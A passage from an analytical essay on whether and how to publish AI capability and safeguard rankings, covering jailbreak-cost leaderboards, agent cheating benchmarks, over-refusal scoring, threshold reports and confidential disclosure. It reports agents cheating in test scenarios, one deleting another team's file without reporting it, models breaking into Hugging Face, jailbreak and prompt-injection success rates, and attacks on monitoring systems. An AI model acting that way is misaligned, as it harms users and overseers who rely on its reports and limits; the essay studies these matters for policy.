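AI companies already use coordinated disclosure for the flaws their models find, as Anthropic did when it withheld details of unrepaired flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview. It is much harder to apply to a model's skill. A software flaw has a maker who can remove it, so a deadline puts pressure on the company that can fix it. When a ranking reveals that a model is good at hacking, its developer can restrict access or strengthen safeguards, but it can't remove the skill from competing models. The hospitals and water companies that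 now need better defences aren't on the leaderboard, so the score puts little pressure on them. Rules for delaying the publication of AI findings also need a different end point, because there is never a time when everybody has installed the patch and publication becomes safe.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. It didn't spread easily from person to person, but in 2011 two research groups showed that it might be able to. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

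The US government had helped pay for the work and asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011, the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let others repeat the experiments. It had no power to forbid publication, but both journals held the papers back. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause ended up lasting about a year.

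Redaction would have worked only if the people who needed the details, such as laboratories in countries where the virus was circulating, could still get them. Officials never found a practical way to give them access. They would have had to decide who qualified, keep hundreds of scientists from passing the information on, and deal with export controls and freedom-of-information law. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February preferred publishing both papers in full after a delay.

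The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. It said the revised papers didn't seem to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It had also seen new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could improve surveillance of the virus, and it considered freely sharing information essential to international cooperation on flu. Fouchier had meanwhile clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

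Not everybody accepted that the evidence had changed. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce the outcome it did. It is still hard to tell who was right. Nobody is publicly known to have misused the papers, but such an attack would be so rare that a decade or so without one is weak evidence that publication was safe. It is also hard to say how much the published mutations have helped surveillance.

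The parallel with AI is closest in the timing. The board saw the papers only after the researchers had made the viruses, and Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September 2011. By then the board could keep the method secret, but not the fact that such viruses could be made. Similarly, a developer that announces an unreleased model's hacking score without explaining how it trained the model still shows its rivals that the skill is attainable.

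But a benchmark score reveals much less than the information that worried the board. A scientific paper has to explain its methods well enough for others to repeat them, while a model's score on a virology test contains no instructions for making a virus. The ranking may point a malicious person to a model that could help, but the knowledge comes from the model, and the developer can still restrict access to the model. If the model were freely available, redacting the score would do little to protect anybody. Advice alone was enough to delay the two papers before the board because they came from academics who depended on public money and wanted to publish in good journals. AI companies publish new scores every few weeks and depend much less on public funding.

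### Why publication helps defenders more in some fields

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that security researchers' claims in favor of openness are often true of software but often false elsewhere. These claims are that attackers will find out anyway, that defenders can't prepare for what they don't know about, and that secrecy only creates a false sense of safety.

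Publication helps attackers little if they would have found the information themselves or couldn't use it, so it most helps those who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. For defenders, the most important questions are whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to get everybody to adopt it.

Software is well suited to disclosure for two reasons. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch completely removes the flaw, and computers can install it automatically. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well know about one before it becomes public. With biological viruses, it may be impossible to develop a defence. There is still no vaccine for HIV, for example. Even when a defence exists, replacing the old system can cost too much. In 2003, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key,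 and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after OpenAI had delayed releasing GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Both OpenAI, which called its decision "responsible disclosure", and its critics, who argued for full disclosure, were borrowing from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe think neither side could assume that the rules of that field applied to AI. Harmful uses of AI often exploit ordinary social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research which could be misused will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and will do so more often than disclosure does in computer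 security.

Their argument is about research, code and trained models, so applying it to scores takes some care. It suggests treating the skills differently. A model that hacks attacks software, where defenders are best placed to respond to a warning, although many organisations patch slowly and industrial equipment may run for years without an update. Defenders can do much less about a high score in hazardous virology. They can stockpile protective equipment and watch for outbreaks, but they had good reasons to do both before anybody tested the model.

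Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. By this standard, TakeOverBench's defence that it only collects existing scores is weaker, because a similar defence could be made for every leaderboard while total attention to dangerous skills kept growing. However, Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the accountability that comes from openness, which favours publishing, and races between developers, which count against it.

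### A grade for something the public may not want

Patients want more skilled surgeons and diners want cleaner kitchens, so the most serious criticism of a report card is usually that sellers game it. The public may not want AI models to get better at hacking, and is even less likely to want them to give better help with weapons-related virology. A capability ranking can therefore cause harm even when developers respond to it honestly, by improving the capabilities it measures.

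Jin and Leslie's results on scores and revenue suggest that sellers try harder once buyers can see the result. That is good for restaurant hygiene, but if hacking rankings had the same effect, they would speed up the spread of a dangerous skill. The signs of lenient inspectors and the missing health benefit are disappointing for restaurants, but they would be mildly reassuring for hacking rankings because they suggest that a public grade can rise a good deal without much change in what it measures.

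The benefit of sorting is also less clear when AI models are ranked by hacking ability. In New York and Pennsylvania, the sickest heart-attack patients moved towards hospitals that could probably treat them better. A hacking ranking could help a hospital's security team find a better model, but it could also help people trying to break into that hospital's systems find one.

How much skill the public wants a model to have depends on who can use it. Few people would object to a more skilled hacking model if only defenders had access. When New York published surgeons' results, it didn't have to worry about who would use a good surgeon's skill. A ranking of models that lists only skill omits the information about access and safeguards that readers need to decide whether a higher score is good news.

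## Ranking safeguards or defensive skill instead

A leaderboard can also reward developers for making their models harder to misuse. A developer that improves its safeguard ranking without gaming the test does what the public wants, much as a restaurant does when it cleans its kitchen to earn an A. Close competition is also less worrying than on a ranking of dangerous capabilities, because developers with similar safeguard scores have a reason to build better protections.

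A safeguard ranking can still take staff away from safety work that nobody ranks. Suppose a developer has 50 researchers on hacking skill, 25 on safeguards against misuse and 25 on other safety work. Under the assumptions of the earlier staffing example, a ranking that makes hacking staff worth 1.5 times as much changes the best split to 60, 20 and 20. If a safeguard ranking then does the same for safeguard staff, the split becomes about 55, 27 and 18. Safeguards end up with more staff than they had before either ranking, but the unranked safety work loses staff each time a ranking is added.

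### What it costs to defeat a model's safeguards

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on July 29, 2026. It ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak, a technique that gets past the model's safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method behind the figures.

Four models were tested against the same 1,500 jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got substantial help with at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

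| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

For the top two models, the ranking can give only a minimum cost. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 attempts doesn't prove that none exists. If each random jailbreak had a 0.3% chance of being universal, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in that many attempts.

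The dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating a real attacker's budget. The counts are probably too low. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against human judgements of 600 attempts, they found it had missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. They didn't directly check whether the dangerous answers were accurate or would help anyone cause harm.

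FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result for Grok 4.5 by describing a $58 attack that drew harmful information from the model in every field. The $58 figure is the cost of a jailbreak that is reliable in at least one field, and none of the expert's 500 jailbreaks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. In cyber, the model's weakest field, the cost was $24.

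To make the ranking less useful to attackers, FAR.AI withheld details of the successful jailbreaks and gave companies the full report before publication. But the results date from the week of July 13, so the companies had little more than two weeks to respond, compared with the 90 days Project Zero gives software makers.

FAR.AI also tests models before release for many leading developers in the industry it ranks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with those developers, but FAR.AI still published poor results for Google and xAI.

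### A standard that every developer can meet

FAR.AI published the ranking with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, which sets out widely available jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. To meet the standard, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no one can reliably use a known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks to get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says other developers already use defences against every weakness it found.

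A model that meets the standard may still be vulnerable, because version 1.0 leaves out more powerful attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Failing is more informative, since it shows that the developer hasn't matched the protection its competitors already provide.

Some model always comes last in a ranking, even if all of them are well protected, whereas every developer can meet a standard. A developer that has met the standard gains nothing from doing more, though this is a limited drawback because an attacker can switch to the weakest model. An attacker who could use any of the four models in the table would pay $58. Making Claude Fable 5 twice as hard to defeat wouldn't change that price, but bringing Grok 4.5 up to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise it to $278.

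FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in public contracts, which would put pressure on the developers at the bottom of the ranking. The standard doesn't settle how much protection a more capable model needs, however. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists this among the questions without an agreed answer.

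### Gray Swan's private tests

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the test items itself and keeps them private to avoid contamination.

The chemical and biological benchmarks cover 54 models and measure the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards in one attempt. Another benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 ordinary scenarios. In one of them, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows these results for three recent models, with lower figures being better:

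| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Cheating rates vary much more across all 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all. The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little.

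A one-attempt figure can also make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give an attacker a 51% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and a 95% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer might ban the attacker before they made that many. But Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

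No company does best on everything. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives results for attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted these attacks best, with break rates of 2.3% and 2.5%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a break rate of 94.3% over 15 attacks.

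Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. A Datadog speaker biography lists him as chair of the safety and security committee on the board of OpenAI, one of the companies in that race, and the OpenAI Foundation still named him as chair in September 2026. OpenAI's models took the top four places on the cheating test.

Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it advertises findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". There is no evidence that these ties affected the results. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, has a written conflict-of-interest policy, and gave a very poor score to Nvidia, its partner on 12 further benchmarks. However, outsiders can't easily check the scores because the test items are private.

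### Why refusals alone are a bad score

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. A ranking that counts only how many harmful requests a model refuses gives first place to a model that refuses everything. Suppose three models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and a combined score gives harmful requests twice the weight of harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
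|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Careful | 95% | 90% | 93 |
| Permissive | 60% | 96% | 72 |

The useless model ranks first on refusals alone and last on the combined score, but its combined rank depends on the weights. If harmful requests counted four times as much, it would score 80 and the permissive model 67.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which a benchmarking firm also launched on December 1, combines refusals and helpful answers in this way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index gives refusals more weight because the harms are serious. The index uses four public tests and one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks. One of the public tests is a version of OR-Bench, which, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, contains harmful requests and harmless ones that sound sensitive.

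Another of the tests is based on *FORTRESS*, which shows how real the trade-off can be. *FORTRESS* (2025) reported these scores, both out of 100, for models that are now old:

| Model | Average risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Among these four models, safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests, with the safest refusing the most and the riskiest the fewest. Scale Labs ranks models on *FORTRESS* by risk alone and shows over-refusal in brackets, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rank above o1 even though it refused four times as many harmless requests. Many users would prefer o1's balance. FAR.AI's costs and Gray Swan's chemical and biological rates don't penalise over-refusal either, although developers still have to keep customers satisfied.

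Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This avoids disputes over which requests a model should refuse, but it leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas that call for judgement. The companies being ranked also had some influence over which harms were included. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, helped create the list of risks released with the index, and industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most. Gray Swan is one of the supporters, so the two rankings are not fully independent.

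### Ranking models on cyber defence

A ranking can also reward useful skill, as long as the skill mainly helps defenders. According to *Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests defensive AI security models* (Daws, 2026), Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index tests models for defensive security work. The index appeared in September 2026 and could help correct the shortage of defensive tests that Epoch AI's collection revealed.

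Defence is harder to score than attack. An attacker who gains full control of a computer has clearly succeeded, but a defender has to search incomplete records without knowing how many signs of an intrusion they contain. In April 2026 the security vendor Simbian tested 11 models on records from Windows computers, with names and addresses changed at random so that memorised data wouldn't help. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs) reported that none of them passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker activity. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 2%, often because they stopped searching too early.

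Simbian concluded that models need a harness to do this work well, but it sells security products and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A defensive ranking should include costs, because in Simbian's benchmark Claude Opus 4.6 found three times as many signs of attack as Gemini 3 Flash but cost about 100 times as much per run. It should also count false alarms, because a model that flagged every event would find all the evidence, just as a model that refused every request would block all the harmful ones.

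Skill at attack evidently doesn't guarantee skill at defence. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models that solved all of RAND's hacking problems, yet it missed more than half of the evidence in Simbian's test. Whether developers can train defence without attack probably depends on the task. A model that searches records for intruders has to recognise an attack without carrying one out, but finding flaws in source code takes much the same skill whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

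Even training that has nothing to do with attacks can improve a model's ability to carry them out. Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which a developer might also pursue to climb a ranking for repairing code. A developer could measure this effect by training a copy of a model only on defensive tasks and testing its attack skill before and after. Until somebody does this for a given ranking, its organisers would do better to score intrusion detection than the discovery of new flaws.

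### What a safeguard score can miss

On a safeguard test, contamination makes a model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to block only the tested attacks. This is a realistic concern, because Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks, expecting developers to have already blocked exact copies. FAR.AI has held back some attacks, so it can check for this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings, so a good score on any one test warrants some caution.

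In covert tests in spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Two of those products come from the companies whose models held up in FAR.AI's tests that July. The two sets of results are compatible, because the auditors used different scenarios and tested earlier in the year. But they show that a company can rank well on one set of attacks and still be vulnerable to another.

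Safeguard scores are least reliable for open-weight models. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, also from GovAI, distinguishes protections built into a model from those its developer applies during use, such as monitoring and access controls. A downloaded copy has only the built-in protections, which its users can remove. Artificial Analysis partly accounts for this by testing open-weight models without separate filters for unsafe content, but its scores still describe the model before anyone modifies it.

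A developer might get more lasting protection by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Gleave is optimistic about this approach. A ranking could reward developers for doing this by letting testers retrain each open-weight model on a fixed budget before scoring it.

A safeguard score also leaves out how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. Suppose one model can answer 90% of a set of dangerous questions, and an attacker gets past its safeguards 5% of the time. A second model can answer only 10%, but the attacker gets past its safeguards 45% of the time. If the safeguards fail equally often on every question, an attempt on either model produces a correct answer 4.5% of the time. The safeguard ranking would still put the first model far ahead, even though it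 would be much more dangerous than the second if someone stole it and removed its safeguards.

### Whether a poor rank has led to improvement

No developer is known to have improved its safeguards because of a poor rank. The closest case is Grok. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for Grok 4.3 in biology, and none were for Grok 4.5. But xAI made that change before the AI Security Leaderboard existed, and Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

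Bad publicity doesn't always get developers to fix weaknesses either. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro still had a publicly known weakness from its predecessor.

The best-protected models also improved without a public ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI had spent more than a year strengthening their layered safeguards before FAR.AI ranked them. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but Gray Swan published both results together, so its ranking can't explain the difference.

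FAR.AI plans to test each major new model, which will allow a better check. If the next Gemini and Grok models resist the published attacks but not the ones FAR.AI held back, their developers have probably trained for the test. If the models resist both, the improvement is more likely to be real. It still might not be due to the ranking, because the companies also received the full report privately and could have fixed the problems without public pressure. FAR.AI could separate the effect of the ranking from that of the private report by sending companies their results several months before publishing the ranks, then comparing the improvements before and after publication.

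## Thresholds, best scores, delays and confidential reports

Testers can also keep measuring dangerous skills but publish fewer details, publish them later, or send them only to a government. Each option can be judged by what a developer would still gain from a high score, what it would still gain from hiding one, and what the public would no longer learn. For example, taking names out of a table removes most of the publicity, but a developer that fears regulators will still want to hide a high score if the regulators see the full results.

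### Publishing less detail

In the comments under Christiano's 2023 essay, a reader who agreed with much of it worried that developers would compete on ARC Evals' tests to show they had the most capable model. The reader suggested publishing only the best performance by any model on each task. Someone on the evaluators' side replied that they had published the number of AI agents that completed each task, which also makes models harder to compare.

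Suppose five developers each enter one model in a hacking test with 100 tasks. The organiser could publish the results in several ways:

| Format | What readers see |
|---|---|
| Named ranking | A 82, B 80, C 61, D 58, E 34 |
| Best result on each task | At least one model solved 91 of the tasks |
| Number of models per task | All five models solved 28 tasks, four solved 22, three solved 16, two solved 14, one solved 11, none solved 9 |
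| Anonymous average | 63 |
| Broad bands | High (70 or more): A and B. Medium (40 to 69): C and D. Low: E |
| Threshold report, with the line at 75 | A and B have crossed the line |

If the organiser publishes only the best result on each task, B's developer gains nothing from overtaking A. It could still gain by solving one of the nine unsolved tasks, because the public figure would rise to 92 and the developer could take the credit. The figure of 91 is also higher than any single model's score. It is a reasonable indication of what an attacker who switches between models could do, but it overstates what an attacker with one model could do.

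Defenders learn more from the number of models that solved each task. They should assume that many attackers can manage the 28 tasks that every model solved, while the 11 that only one model solved may be out of reach for anyone without access to that model. Booz Allen's results would be almost as useful to a defender if they were reported as counts like these. According to The Next Web, four of the 18 models tested took full control of the test network, and four more moved from machine to machine inside it. Only one could take control without a stolen login. A company can learn from these counts that it should worry about stolen logins, without knowing which model ranked first.

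An anonymous average is a poor warning because the strongest model matters most. Five models that each solved 63 tasks would have the same average as the five in the table, and adding a weak model would lower the average without making anyone safer. But an average does hide a close race. Model A's developer can calculate that the other four models average 58.25 tasks, but not that one of them is only two tasks behind.

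The average also reveals individual scores if the organiser updates it after every release. If a sixth model raises it from 63 to 66, that model must have scored 6 × 66 − 5 × 63 = 81. Even if the organiser rounds both averages to whole numbers, readers can place the new score between 76 and 86. Adding several models at once, on fixed dates, would hide individual scores better.

Broad bands hide the two-point difference between A and B, which could easily be due to chance. However, they make a single point very valuable near a boundary, as with the restaurants in Los Angeles that scored exactly 90. A model that solves 68% of such tasks on average has about a 37% chance of reaching 70 on a 100-task test. If its developer runs the test three times and reports the best result, the chance rises to about 75%. A developer that wants to stay out of the top band could report its worst run instead.

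All these formats fail if developers publish their own scores. Anyone can run a test whose tasks are public, so Microsoft could have advertised its CyberGym result even if the test's makers had published only an average. An organiser that wants to prevent this has to keep the tasks private and make developers agree not to announce their results. But outsiders such as Epoch AI use named scores to check companies' claims, and the agreement would make that harder.

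### Reporting that a model has crossed a line

A threshold report states whether a model has crossed a defined danger level, without giving a score or rank. The levels usually come from a developer's own safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities would be dangerous and which protections each would require. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

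- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help
- it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

These conditions describe what a model can do in the world, so no benchmark score can determine whether a model meets them. The developer has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

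OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this only the night before. It gave no scores, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

By September 1, Astra had become the first model OpenAI designated Critical, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model on September 3, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers.

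A developer gains less from making its model slightly better at hacking under a threshold report than under a ranking. In the five-model example, B has already crossed the threshold, so its developer would get no further credit if B caught up with A. A developer may still test weakly to avoid triggering costly safeguards, unless it adds them whenever it can't rule out the danger, as OpenAI did in August.

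When companies report only the level a model has reached, the public misses most of the information about progress between thresholds. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol was still at High in August. Someone who followed only these labels would have seen no change for six months, even though OpenAI's models became much better at hacking in that time. More levels would reveal more of this progress, but a framework with 20 levels would be close to a leaderboard. Companies also define their levels differently, which discourages competition for the same label but makes it harder to compare models.

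A threshold report can still reach readers sooner than a ranking. The index Booz Allen published in September didn't include Astra, although OpenAI had announced a day earlier that the model was at the Critical level.

### The label as an advertisement

The Critical label signals to customers that a model is unusually capable. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opened by calling Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and reported in the next sentence that it was the company's first to reach Critical. With an IPO ahead, OpenAI had another reason to care how investors would read the label. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing quickly while assuring governments that their models were safe.

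The September 1 statement also included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and OpenAI said Astra needed far less text than GPT-5.6 Sol to exploit more recent flaws. The tested version had the access given to approved defenders, so most customers couldn't buy it. Readers who wanted to compare OpenAI with its rivals could ignore the threshold and use these results.

However, the label also brings delays and restrictions. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It also warned customers that the new safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company that only wanted publicity could get it with less disruption by ranking first on CyberGym. There is no evidence that OpenAI pushed Astra past the threshold to earn the label, and it would have wanted a more capable model anyway.

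A threshold report's advertising value probably depends on how the developer presents it. The August 7 announcement was less useful as advertising because it came almost four weeks before launch and contained no scores, although it mentioned "significant advancements in agentic coding", which customers pay for. A developer could reduce the advertising value further by leaving commercial skills out of threshold reports. A government institute could also issue the reports in the same plain form for every company. The first company to reach a level would still gain some prestige, but the tenth would gain little.

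### Publishing later

A high hacking score helps a developer most when it launches a model. If testers withheld the score for several months, a newer model might already be on sale by the time they published it. The score would then attract fewer customers, and rivals would learn less from it about the current state of the race. A developer that fears regulators would gain only time from the delay, because the score would still come out.

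Delaying publication of a score gives defenders less time to prepare. Suppose testers hold back a closed model's score for 90 days, as Project Zero does with details of software flaws. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, defenders would have one to four months after publication before attackers could download a similarly capable model. A six-month delay would leave them a month at most. The testers could avoid most of this loss by telling defenders the score privately at the start.

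Delaying publication also does little for a model that is already on sale, because rivals can test it themselves. Delay is most useful for unreleased models, whose developers can choose not to publish. But a developer seeking attention will want to publish early, so the testers would need an agreement that binds the developer too.

Old results may also be hard to interpret. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Scores on a test that nearly every new model passes are of little use to defenders, although researchers can still use them to study past progress.

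The length of a delay should probably depend on whether readers could do harm with the finding before defences are ready. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic said the attacks didn't affect any system in use. It withheld the details of other weaknesses it found in cryptography that protects the internet.

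### Telling the government first

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes a confidential reporting channel. Developers and others who found evidence of a dangerous capability would report it to a central coordinator, which would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to investigate or prepare defences.

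The United States now has parts of such a system. The June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register, creates a clearing house where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. It also limits the government's voluntary preview of the most capable hacking models to 30 days. Both measures deal with cybersecurity, and the order provides no equivalent channel for a developer that discovers its model has a dangerous skill in virology.

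When only the government can see a developer's score, the developer can't use it to attract customers and rivals can't react to it. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel therefore led advanced developers to report more of the dangers they found. But the model accounts only for fear of rivals and leaves out fear of the government. After the Commerce Department's order took Claude Fable 5 off the market, a developer might reasonably worry that a confidential report would lead to restrictions on its own model. A confidential channel will work better if developers know in advance what the government can do with their reports.

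The first big public test of this approach came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses didn't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both planned to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

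The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. They didn't explain why, but without the dates, outsiders can't tell which company was first or how quickly either company's models were improving. A joint statement without dates gives each company less to boast about than two competing announcements would. It still shows customers and rivals that both companies have unreleased models good enough to find such weaknesses, and that may impress them more than any benchmark score.

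*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week before the statement, when confidentiality was hardest on the public. On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the newer cryptographic standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for an immediate speed-up in replacing older encryption. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

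Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported speculation that two of the most widely used kinds of encryption were completely broken and that banks had only days or weeks. These rumours spread because neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the weaknesses broke the affected standards or only made them somewhat weaker than expected.

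The companies had good reason not to name an algorithm, since attackers with capable AI could then have concentrated on it. But they could have published much of the December 5 statement on Wednesday, alongside the NSA's warning. Readers needed to know that the newer standards were safe, that Monday's result was unrelated, and that they had time to switch, and saying so would not have shown attackers where to look. A confidential report therefore needs a public statement ready for when the news gets out, especially if the government is about to ask thousands of organisations to act on it.

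Permanent secrecy has other drawbacks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to President Trump in September, asking him to publish the framework for the government's early access to AI models (ARI, 2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts for security. But they argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress can't legislate well without seeing it. These objections are mainly about the rules of the process, which a government could publish while keeping every score secret.

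Outsiders also need some assurance that the confidential results are sound. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators get the same kind of access as a company's own staff and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would tell readers whether a deletion affected their conclusions.

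Two early trials suggest that this is feasible but depends heavily on access. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine some of the relevant data.

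### Tests with hidden answers or hidden evidence

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge can spread that knowledge, because the answer key is a collection of expert advice. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes publishing the questions with hashed answers. A hash function always turns the same text into the same string of characters, but nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the text. Someone testing a model hashes its answer and checks whether the result matches the published string.

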